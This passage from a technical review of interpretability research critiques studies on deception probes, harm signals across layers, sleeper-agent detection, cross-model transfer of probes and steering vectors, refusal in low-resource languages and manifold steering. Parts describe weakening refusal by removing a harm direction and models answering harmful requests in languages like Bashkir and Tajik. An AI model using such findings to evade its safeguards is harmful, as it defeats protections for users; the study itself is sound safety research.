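| Gemma 3 12B | 0.94 | 0.88 | 100% | 84% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.96 | 0.87 | 100% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 100% | 100% |

Only two of the four models show a clear difference. Lower similarity also means the deceptive activations are more spread out, which seems to contradict the idea that they occupy a smaller region. Yuan and colleagues suggest that deceptive answers form separate islands, with lower probability in the gaps between them.

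Such gaps are mathematically impossible if the model converts these activations directly into its output, as the description of them as last-layer representations implies. The probability of token A is then

$$p_A(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq A} e^{(w_j - w_A) \cdot x}}$$

where $w_j$ is the vector of output weights for token $j$. This probability exceeds 50% exactly when the sum is less than 1. The sum is a convex function of $x$, so if it is below 1 at both ends of a straight line, it is below 1 everywhere between them. Yuan and colleagues followed an arc instead of a straight line, but the arc bulges away from the origin, which only makes the negative exponents more negative. A path can therefore drop below 50% only if at least one of its ends was at or below 50% already.

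The results fit this explanation. In Olmo, the average probability along the deceptive paths was 0.66, compared with 0.98 along the honest ones. In Gemma 3 12B, 161 of the 192 deceptive paths stayed above 50%, and adding strong noise didn't change that number. The test probably detected less confident answers rather than islands. Reasoning made the models recommend honesty more often, but there is little evidence that the geometry of deception is the cause.

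### The harm signal across layers

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* follows an activation through the layers instead of through the tokens, and describes how a harm signal grows with depth. At each layer, the method uses linear discriminant analysis to fit a direction that separates harmful prompts from safe ones. This analysis adjusts the difference between the two groups' means for the variation within each group. The method then takes the cosine between that direction and the activation at the prompt's last token. In Llama 3.1 8B, this cosine stayed near zero until about layer 8. It then rose steadily to about 0.4 or more for harmful prompts, while for safe prompts it averaged close to zero throughout.

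The path is a series of 32 probe scores that separate the two groups better as depth increases. Every layer has its own direction, so the path doesn't show the activation moving along a single harm axis.

A small classifier uses seven features of the path, such as its final value, how consistently it rises and the layer at which it first passes a threshold. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine missed harmful prompts and false alarms into one number out of 100.

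| Input to the classifier | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole path along random directions | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| Harm direction, last layer only | 84.7 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Harm direction, best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| Whole path along harm directions | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

Using the whole path scores only 0.8 to 1.3 points higher than a simple probe at the best layer. For OLMo 2, the gain is 1.0 point on the seven benchmarks with results for both methods. An appendix reports 1.8 points, but it compares averages over different sets of benchmarks. The random directions score within ten points of the harm directions, so much of the performance doesn't depend on finding a direction specific to harm.

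The path helped more with jailbreaks, raising OLMo 2's score on WildJailbreak from 96.5 at the best single layer to 98.4. The paper attributes this to jailbreaks hiding their purpose, which the model works out gradually over the layers. But in Llama the signal crossed its threshold at about layer 7 for jailbreaks and layer 14 for direct harmful requests. If the signal tracked hidden intent, the direct requests should have crossed first.

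The directions may partly detect the style of jailbreak prompts, because WildJailbreak and the training data share a source. On 412 jailbreaks chosen to be unlike the training data, the score fell to 95.7, still slightly above the best separate safety classifier's 94.8.

Removing the harm direction at the layer where the signal rose fastest reduced Llama's refusals of jailbreaks from 94.5% to 61.0%. Removing it at layer 4 or layer 30 left refusals at 88–89%. The harm direction therefore seems to affect refusal mainly in the middle layers, although removing a random direction for comparison would help rule out general disruption as the cause. Each test also removed one direction at one layer, so the result supports using a simple probe as much as using a path.

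### Curvature and sleeper agents

Researchers at Anthropic have trained *sleeper agents*, models with hidden backdoors, and detected them with linear probes that were more than 99% accurate. Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, argues that deliberately planting a backdoor may create an unusually clear linear signal, which deception that arises naturally might lack. He proposed measuring the shape of the residual stream's path instead:

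$$A' = \sum_i \left(S_i + \gamma \kappa_i\right)$$

Here $S_i$ is the length of step $i$, $\kappa_i$ is how sharply the path bends there, and $\gamma$ sets how much the bending counts. Each layer contributes two steps, one for attention and one for the feed-forward network. Distances count more in directions that affect the model's output.

Manson tested two small, unmodified models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, rather than a sleeper agent. He gave each model five versions of one conversation in which a user asks whether the assistant's earlier recommendation should be disclosed. The versions differ in the thoughts and final statement attributed to the assistant, which range from honest to malicious. He collected 100 replies per version from each model, and three other language models rated how transparent each reply was and whether it was explanatory, evasive or manipulative.

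In both models, explanatory replies had a higher $A'$ than evasive ones, although Manson expected deception to produce more complex paths. For Llama on the deceptive version, $A'$ averaged 1,276 for replies of low transparency, 2,971 for medium and 2,396 for high, but the medium and high averages come from only five and two replies, respectively. Manson adjusted for reply length, but $A'$ could still reflect how much a reply explains.

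The results for Gemma are weaker. On the deceptive version, the raters were unanimous on 61 replies and gave them all the same rating, so no comparison was possible. On the honest version, they were unanimous on 63 replies, of which 60 were evasive and had low transparency, so the reported difference in $A'$ ($p = 0.048$) depends on the other three. When unanimity was not required, $p$ was 0.555. With two models, five versions and two kinds of rating, chance alone could easily produce one value just below 0.05, though Manson takes the lower $p$ as evidence that noisy ratings had hidden a real pattern.

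He also didn't train a probe on the same replies, so the study can't show that curvature detects anything a probe would miss. A fair comparison would fit both methods on some versions of the conversation and test them on another. It would also include a classifier that uses only the text of the replies, since the raters saw only the text.

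## Aligning representations across models and languages

Individual neurons in one monkey don't correspond to individual neurons in another, and the same is true of the components of Llama and Gemma activations. A refusal direction or deception probe from one model is therefore meaningless in another. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing only distances within each system, but it can't translate a direction from one system to the other. That requires a map between the two spaces, which neuroscientists have several ways of fitting.

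### Matching activity between brains

The problem arises even within one animal, because implanted electrodes pick up different neurons over time. In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020) recorded six monkeys making the same reaching movements for up to two years. They used PCA to reduce each day's recordings to 8 to 15 dimensions, then aligned the reduced recordings across days with *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA).

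CCA takes two sets of signals from matching moments. It finds the weighted sum of the first set and the weighted sum of the second that correlate most strongly, then the next-best pair, and so on. *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons* sets out the calculation. If $X_A$ and $X_B$ hold the two sets of signals, with one row per moment and the averages subtracted, then

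$$X_A = Q_A R_A, \qquad X_B = Q_B R_B, \qquad Q_A^\top Q_B = U S V^\top$$

The columns of each $Q$ are uncorrelated versions of the original signals, all with the same variance. The diagonal of $S$ holds the canonical correlations, and the weights are $R_A^{-1}U$ and $R_B^{-1}V$.

In one monkey, alignment raised the similarity between activity on different days from 38% to 93% of the similarity between two blocks of trials on the same day.

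Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, used the method to align activity across animals. Motor cortex activity from three monkeys aligned almost as well between monkeys as between two sets of trials from the same monkey. A decoder trained on one monkey's aligned activity could predict another's hand movements. Activity aligned less well between mice, whose movements varied more.

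CCA maximizes correlation, so it will find some even in unrelated data. If there are as many dimensions as time points, it finds a perfect correlation between two sets of noise. Safaie and colleagues therefore also aligned randomly chosen stretches of behaviour as a control, which gave much lower correlations. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so applying CCA to them requires either a great many prompts or reducing the dimensions with PCA first.

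Safaie and colleagues trained pairs of artificial networks to produce nearly the same movements from dissimilar internal activity. Similar behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that two systems' internal activity will align, and two chatbots that refuse the same requests may do so through different internal processes.

### Procrustes alignment and hyperalignment

CCA can stretch the space as well as turn it. *Procrustes alignment* is stricter, because it allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve every distance and angle. Given matched points $a_i$ and $b_i$, it finds the matrix

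$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \sum_i \lVert b_i - R a_i \rVert^2$$

The solution comes from the matrix $C = \sum_i b_i a_i^\top$. If its singular value decomposition is $USV^\top$, then $R = UV^\top$.

Suppose two models with two-component activations respond to the same four prompts:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (−1.6, 1.2) |
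| 4 | (0, −2) | (1.6, −1.2) |

Multiplying out the pairs and adding them gives

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & -6.4 \\ 1.6 & 4.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first factor is a rotation by about 53 degrees, and the second contains only scale. Dropping the scale leaves $R$, which maps each of model A's points exactly onto model B's. $R$ can also map directions that were not used in the fit, such as (1, 1) in model A, which becomes (−0.2, 1.4) in model B. Using (1, 1) unchanged in model B would give a direction about 53 degrees off.

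In *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space*, Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011) extended this to groups of people and called it *hyperalignment*. They scanned 21 people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and took 1,000 voxels from a region involved in recognising objects. They aligned the second person's responses to the first person's, the third's to the average of those two, and so on through the group. They then realigned everyone to the group average.

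Using rotations fitted on one half of the film, the researchers tried to identify 18-second segments of the other half from one person's responses by comparing them only with other people's responses. They succeeded 70.6% of the time, against 32.0% when they matched the brains by anatomy. Chance was below 1%. Rotations fitted on still pictures of a few categories worked for those pictures but not for the film. A map may therefore fail on material unlike what it was fitted on, so one fitted on encyclopedia text may not carry over a direction for harm correctly.

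### The best probe and the best steering direction

A researcher has to choose a direction before transferring it to another model. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions for detecting a concept with directions for steering the model towards it. Their main concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, not refusal. They used true and false answers from TruthfulQA and positive and negative Yelp reviews, and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

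A small example shows why the two directions can differ. Suppose the average activations for true and false answers differ by 1 along each of two components, so the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ is (1, 1). Within each group, the first component has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1, with no correlation. The mean difference gives both components equal weight although the first is noisier. The *Fisher discriminant* corrects for this with the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$:

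$$\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If both groups are normally distributed, the discriminant raises the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.79. But true answers still differ from false ones by (1, 1) on average, so pushing an activation along (0.25, 1) moves it to a region where true answers aren't usually found.

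Sadeghi and Becker connected the two directions with a continuous family:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

When $\lambda$ is 0, this is the discriminant, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches the mean difference. In the example, setting $\lambda$ to the average variance of 2.5 gives a direction proportional to (0.54, 1). With real data, $\lambda$ must be above zero because researchers have fewer examples than an activation has components, so $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse.

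Stronger steering changes a model's behaviour more, whatever the direction, so they compared directions at strengths that produced equal side effects. They measured the side effect as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences. For truthfulness, they measured the steering effect as the change in how strongly the model favoured the true answer over the best false one.

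In all three models and for both concepts, probes worked best with $\lambda$ near the average variance, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, with $\lambda$ between 10 and 316 times the average variance. In a separate test at ten depths in each model, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 cases.

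How well a probe direction steers the model depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27–56% better. That gain shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering. In Gemma, the mean difference for truthfulness was barely better than chance as a probe (0.596) but still steered the model.

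Much of this follows from simple geometry. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that behaviour responds only to the component of the steering vector along the mean difference, and this assumption predicted the shape of the steering curve well in all six cases. The result may also help explain why Ying and colleagues obtained only small effects when they steered along directions from truth probes. It applies most directly to probes computed by this formula, since a trained classifier can find a somewhat different direction.

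### Separate rules for probes and steering

Steering directions and probes also need different rules for moving between models. Suppose model B represents everything as model A does but multiplies the first component by 10. A steering direction is a change in the activation, so the same map applies to it as to activations, and (1, 1) becomes (10, 1). A probe is a set of weights, so the probe (0.25, 1) has to become (0.025, 1) to offset the larger first component and give the same scores in model B. The steering rule would instead change it to (2.5, 1). The noisy first component would then dominate the score, and the AUROC would fall from 0.79 to 0.64.

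In general, if $M_{A \to B}$ is the matrix that predicts model B's activations from model A's, and $M_{B \to A}$ is the matrix for the reverse prediction, the rules are

$$\delta_B = M_{A \to B}\,\delta_A, \qquad w_B = M_{B \to A}^\top\, w_A$$

for a steering direction $\delta$ and a probe $w$. With a pure rotation the two rules coincide, so the distinction disappears under Procrustes alignment.

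Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps by regression on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts, without labels for truth or sentiment. Probes transferred to Gemma with the probe rule kept 86–91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probe, while those transferred with the steering rule kept between −10% and 17%.

The table shows how much performance each direction kept under its own rule, as a share of the performance of the receiving model's own probe or mean difference.

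| From and to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Transferred probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, and steering kept a smaller share than probing in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker set thresholds in advance of 80% for strong sharing and 50% for weak. By these thresholds, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive, mostly because the share kept by steering fell between the two. All 12 comparisons come from the same three models, so a peculiarity of one model affects many of them.

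Part of the gap arises because AUROC levels off near its maximum of 1, where a probe can lose a third of the separation between the groups and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the separation itself, probes kept only 65–79% of it and did better than steering in 9 comparisons instead of 11. Probes still did better in all six comparisons for truthfulness.

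The maps may also be part of the problem. They accounted for 48–70% of the variance in the receiving model's activations on new neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts about truth and sentiment. Haxby and colleagues' rotations similarly failed outside the pictures they were fitted on. But poor fit can't be the whole explanation, because for truthfulness, steering transferred worst into Gemma even though the maps into Gemma fitted best.

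A direction taken from one model can also work in another without resembling the second model's own direction. The sentiment directions transferred to Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean-difference direction, but they steered Gemma about 70% as strongly as that direction did. A low cosine between two models' refusal directions would therefore be weak evidence that refusal doesn't transfer.

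Sadeghi and Becker's third concept is closer to refusal. They gave the models 4,000 factual questions, allowed them to answer "I don't know", and compared the questions that a model never got right in six attempts with the rest. The models declined most of the questions, so the resulting direction mostly separates those a model will decline from those it will answer correctly. Steering along it raised the share of questions declined by 18–44 percentage points among those the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, but by only 2–5 points among those they had got wrong consistently. When transferred between models, probes for this concept kept 89–96% of their above-chance AUROC, while steering with the mean difference kept 30–79% of its effect on the inconsistent errors. These are refusals for lack of knowledge, like those Son and colleagues studied, and the refusal of harmful requests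 may transfer differently.

### Transferring safety interventions

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) used learned maps to transfer steering vectors between models, both for refusing harmful requests and for removing backdoors. The vectors changed the receiving models' outputs in predictable ways. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and they propose using small models to make larger ones safer.

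A model can refuse in words and still carry out the request through a tool, for example by filtering job applicants by the neighbourhood they live in. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, looked for a direction associated with such unsafe tool calls. They sampled four responses to each input and found the fraction $z_i$ that were unsafe. They then weighted the activation $x_i$ before the response by how far this fraction lay from the average:

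$$d \propto \sum_i (z_i - \bar{z})\,x_i$$

If every input were either always safe or always unsafe, this would be the mean-difference direction. Well-behaved models give few unsafe responses to learn from, so the researchers also applied labels from a compressed copy of each model to the original model's activations.

Bonás and colleagues estimated a direction from five languages in Llama 3.1 8B, and it reduced unsafe tool calls in Arabic, which wasn't one of the five, by about 22 percentage points. They also transferred directions from smaller models to larger ones, up to 70 billion parameters, using maps fitted only on harmless inputs. Both models in each pair came from the same family, which is probably an easier test than transferring between families.

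In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) transferred labels for many concepts at once. They started from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, whose features already had plain-English descriptions, and fitted maps between those features and other models' activations on 500,000 ordinary texts. Procrustes alignment did better than the other methods they tried at both finding features and steering. In one demonstration, they combined several features related to secrets and deception, found two matching features in a Llama model, and steered another version of Llama towards text on that theme. However, writing about deception is different from deceiving, so a feature found this way may not be active when a model lies.

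*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) takes a safety direction from a language model and uses it to make image and video generators produce less unsafe content. It reports results comparable to those of directions learned in the generators themselves. The researchers steered the separate network that the image generators use to read the user's prompt, so the direction was mapped from one representation of text to another, which is a smaller step than mapping it from text to images.

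### A deception probe in other model families

*Rift* describes each activation by its cosine similarity to the same model's activations for 48 neutral prompts. The prompts are the same for every model, so any activation becomes a list of 48 numbers, and a probe trained on one model can be applied to another without fitting a map between them. The study used three models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Phi-3 mini and SmolLM2 1.7B. The lies it studied were false answers to simple factual questions, told as part of a role-play.

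Probes trained on one model detected lies in the others with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98. When the type of lie also changed, from role-play to a bluffing game or vice versa, the average AUROC was 0.821.

Because the prompts that asked for a lie were longer than those that asked for an honest answer, *Rift* adds neutral filler to the honest prompts until the lengths match. With this control, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained high, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer involving Phi-3 failed or reversed. The AUROC for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0.

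The filler must have moved Phi-3's activations in the direction the probe classifies as deceptive, because the ranking reversed so completely. The paper notes that Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to the filler but does not determine whether prompt length explains the original result. Either way, the probe responds to something other than deception in Phi-3.

The control worked better across languages. A probe trained on Qwen's English lies had an AUROC of 1.000 on its lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even when the prompts were of equal length. But only the lie prompts contained an instruction to play a role, so the probe may have detected that instruction.

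Steering along the deception direction failed. Adding it to honest answers on eight questions never produced a plausible lie, and subtracting it from lies never restored the truth. The direction was a mean difference, so the fact that good probes can make poor steering directions doesn't explain the failure. Some steered answers read like fiction, which suggests that the direction partly represents role-play.

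### Refusal in different languages

Within one model, prompts in every language produce activations in the same space, so researchers can compare directions across languages without first mapping one space onto another. In 2025, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported that refusal directions are largely shared across the languages in which a model has effective safety training.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested languages with much less training data. She translated harmful and harmless prompts into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and gave them to Qwen 2.5 14B. The model answered 4.9% of the harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

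The refusal direction for Belarusian was closely aligned with the English one. The Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to the English one at layer 30, the layer used for the main comparison, with a cosine of about −0.01. Bashkir and English were most similar at layers 35 to 40, which suggests that the model represents the distinction later for Bashkir. For Tajik, similarity to English peaked earlier, at layers 20 to 25. Ivanova does not report separately testing whether a Bashkir direction from the later layers affects refusal.

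The English direction transferred better than the Bashkir one. Adding the English direction reduced the share of harmful requests that the model answered to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, whereas the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on refusal in English. One likely reason is that the model rarely refuses in Bashkir, so contrasting harmful and harmless Bashkir prompts captures little about refusal. Poor translation could also weaken the contrast, and Ivanova was least able to check the Bashkir text.

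She concludes that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably affects refusal in any language, but her figures for Tajik are less clear-cut. Intervening with the Tajik direction changed the answer rate for harmful requests by 47 percentage points in Belarusian and 28 in English.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied 23 languages in three models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with abundant data and 43.9% in those with the least data, such as Khmer and Yoruba. They built a single harm direction from ten well-resourced languages and scored prompts in the other languages along that direction. The scores separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, including many where the models usually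 failed to refuse.

The scores had shifted, however. Suppose harmful prompts in English score around 6, harmless ones score around 0, and the model refuses anything above 3. If every score in Khmer is 4 points lower, harmful prompts score around 2 and harmless ones around −4. The two groups are as far apart as in English, but the model doesn't refuse the harmful prompts. Consistent with this, in the languages with the least data, Aziz and colleagues had to add more of the harm direction to get the most refusals.

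One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold for a separate classifier that uses these scores. With 32 of each, Aziz and colleagues used a classifier to decide when to steer the model towards refusal and when to steer it away. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts widened from about 34 percentage points to 54.5 in the six languages with the least data.

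The title overstates the result, since some harmful prompts were not refused even after the researchers added the direction. The harmless prompts also come from a general collection of instructions, so the AUROC may partly reflect differences in style or topic.

The shifted threshold can't explain Ivanova's result for Bashkir at layer 30. A cosine of about zero between the English and Bashkir directions means that harmful and harmless Bashkir prompts have nearly the same average score along the English direction, and moving a threshold can't separate groups whose scores overlap that much. The two studies used different Qwen models, and Aziz and colleagues didn't include Bashkir. Scoring Bashkir prompts along the English direction at layers 35 to 40 would show whether the harmful and harmless prompts separate there, in which case a new threshold at those layers might be enough.

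## Steering along curved manifolds

Adding a fixed vector to an activation moves it in a straight line. If a model represents a property along a curve, a straight line between two points on that curve passes through activations that the model may never produce on its own. Some researchers therefore steer along the curve. Their approach assumes that the manifold reflects a real constraint on the network and isn't just a convenient description of its activity. Some of the best evidence for such a constraint comes from studies of monkeys.

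### Learning inside and outside the manifold

In 2014, Sadtler and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys to move a cursor with a brain–computer interface, which converted the activity of 85 to 91 neural units in the motor cortex into cursor velocity. At the start of each session, they found a 10-dimensional space, which they called the *intrinsic manifold*, that contained the population's characteristic activity patterns. The cursor's velocity had only two dimensions, so many patterns could produce the same movement.

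The researchers then changed the mapping from activity to velocity in one of two ways. After a *within-manifold* change, the cursor's velocity still depended on activity in the 10-dimensional space, but the familiar patterns moved the cursor differently. An *outside-manifold* change made the velocity depend on combinations of activity that the population didn't normally produce. In a summary from NICHD, a US government health institute, Sadtler compares the task to using a computer mouse turned upside down.

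The monkeys easily learned the within-manifold changes but struggled more with the outside-manifold ones. When they did learn, they mostly reused their existing patterns for different intended movements. The manifold therefore predicted what the animals could learn quickly, although it didn't make other patterns impossible. The cause of the constraint is less clear. The wiring of the network may explain why neural activity has so few dimensions, but *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* gives the simplicity of most experimental tasks as another possible reason.

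A researcher can insert an unusual activation directly into a language model, so the model doesn't have to learn to produce it. The effect depends on how the later layers respond.

### Chords and arcs

Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Monday and Thursday are three steps apart, or about 154 degrees. The midpoint of a straight line between two points separated by an angle $\theta$ is $\cos(\theta/2)$ from the centre. Halfway through steering in a straight line from Monday to Thursday, the activation is therefore only 0.22 from the centre, deep inside the circle. For neighbouring days the distance is 0.90, so a straight line stays close to the circle over short distances.

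A curved path keeps the radius at 1 and passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. Real activations don't come with a formula for the curve, so researchers average the activations for each known value and fit a *spline*, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, through the averages. If $s(u)$ is the point on the spline at position $u$, the two paths from $u_0$ to $u_1$ are

$$x_{\text{straight}}(t) = (1-t)\,s(u_0) + t\,s(u_1), \qquad x_{\text{curved}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

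where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Both paths start and end at the same activations. The choice between them matters only if the researcher wants to stop somewhere in between.

### Estimates of a mean and a spread

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.2 1B. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution. The model has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so the researchers could calculate the mean and standard deviation of its prediction from the output probabilities.

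They varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, then varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. The activations formed two roughly perpendicular curves. To steer the predicted mean from 300 to 500, they subtracted the average activation for 300 from the average for 700 and added half the difference. The predicted mean moved as intended, but the standard deviation rose well above 100. When they moved the activations along a spline instead, the mean shifted and the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100.

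The spline had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers fitted it to examples with means between 300 and 700, while the straight vector used only the two ends. A straight vector from the average for 300 to the average for 500 would also have ended on the curve.

Curvature may not be what widened the predictions, either. The researchers steered at the last layer, after which the model only rescales the activation and applies a linear map to get its *logits*, the scores it converts into probabilities. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the logit of a number $n$ is $-(n-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Averaging the logits for means of 300 and 700 involves the sum

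$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(n-300)^2 + (n-700)^2\right] = (n-500)^2 + 200^2$$

The last term is the same for every number, so it doesn't affect the probabilities, and the average is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the original standard deviation. Rescaling can only make it narrower, because the vector at the midpoint of a chord is shorter than the vectors at its ends, and the model stretches it back to full length. If the model's predictions were exactly normal, straight steering at this layer couldn't widen them. The widening must come from departures from the normal shape, probably because the model gives numbers far from the mean more probability than a normal distribution would.

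The model's predicted spread widens when it changes its own estimate of the mean. In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues drew the first 1,000 numbers from a distribution with a mean of 300 and the rest from one with a mean of 700. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread took about 300 tokens to return to its true value. A wider prediction is reasonable just after the numbers change, so straight steering may produce something like the model's ordinary uncertainty. Comparing the steered activations with those recorded just after a switch would test this.

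The researchers also steered with probes, training a classifier to identify the mean from the activations, which gave one weight vector for each mean. Steering along the difference between the vectors for 700 and 300 again widened the spread of the predictions. Moving gradually through the vectors for the intermediate means preserved the spread, but only between means of about 300 and 500.

Mapping more than one property at a time may take a lot of data. Sarfati and colleagues tried and failed to predict the activations for every combination of mean and standard deviation by adding the two curves together. A researcher who wants to change one property while holding several others fixed might need examples of many combinations.

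### Reproducing the result

In May 2026, an independent researcher repeated the study as a project for an AI safety course and described it in *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The researcher reproduced the main effect, in which both kinds of steering change the mean but straight steering also widens the spread, while steering along the spline leaves it nearly constant. The gradual path through the probe vectors also kept the spread fairly steady over a substantial range, although the researcher had to guess some details of the method. Adding the two curves together failed in the same way as before.

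The researcher could not reproduce one set of published numbers. Sarfati and colleagues estimated the probe vector for an intermediate mean, such as 350, from the vectors for other means, then reported the cosine between this estimate and a vector trained directly on that mean. The researcher's cosines were much lower, and changing the probe type, the layer, the number of training runs and the estimation method did not bring them up to the published values. When the researcher ran the original team's released code, it produced probes with nearly the same accuracy as the published ones but the same low cosines. The researcher suspects that the public code lacks some step of the analysis.

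This failure weakens the evidence that the probe vectors form a smooth family, in which one could fill in missing vectors from the others, though the researcher still found that they varied gradually with the mean. It doesn't affect the result for steering along the spline, which doesn't use probes.

Sarfati and colleagues also found that the number of dimensions spanned by the probe vectors rose from layer to layer and then dropped at the last one. The researcher reproduced this drop when training the probes with AdamW, the optimisation algorithm used in the original study. With a different algorithm, L-BFGS, the drop disappeared and the number of dimensions was low at every layer. Standardising the activations before using L-BFGS partly restored the pattern. The drop therefore depends at least partly on how the probes are fitted, so it isn't safe to treat it as a property of the model's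 representations.

In the interactive notebook *The Shape of Beliefs*, Peronnet also replicates the study and extends the steering to 90 cities and their monuments. Peronnet likewise notes that the original paper leaves some settings unclear.

### The days of the week

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) applied curved steering to more familiar concepts, such as days of the week. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer, and fitted a spline through the seven averages. The averages lay in calendar order around a loop. The model's output probabilities formed a similar loop, because most of the probability the model didn't give to its answer went to the days next to it.

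Steering along the spline from Monday to Thursday moved the probability through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Steering in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't adjacent. Goodfire, the company behind this study and that of Sarfati and colleagues, also has an online demonstration, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, in which the straight path also makes the model predict words that aren't days.

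To measure how natural each path was, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second spline through the model's normal output probabilities. They then averaged the distance from each steered output to the nearest point on this spline. The distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ was $-\ln\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$, which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical.

| Concept | Straight steering | Curved steering |
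|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved path again has a built-in advantage, since it passes through the average activation for every day along the way. A second experiment partly avoids this problem by searching for activations that would produce a chosen path through the output probabilities, without requiring them to lie on the activation spline. The resulting activations followed the spline more closely than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays.

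### Seven separate states

A smooth curve through seven averages doesn't show that the points between them represent anything in the model. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this by steering around the weekday loop at layer 2 of the same model, which left most of the network to process the change. The output changed in steps, staying nearly constant near each day and changing rapidly between days. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response. When they repeated the early steering on Wurgaft and colleagues' prompts, they again saw steps. Smooth changes after late steering may therefore reflect how the last layers turn activations into probabilities. The same concern applies to the results of Sarfati and colleagues, who steered at the last layer.

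Gupta and colleagues then looked for what the points between days might represent. One candidate was the time of day, since late Monday is close to Tuesday. Adding a clock time to a sentence shifted the activation around the loop by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. When the model had to predict an hour, steering halfway to the next day changed its prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Steering by the same amount in a direction outside the loop changed the prediction by one to two hours.

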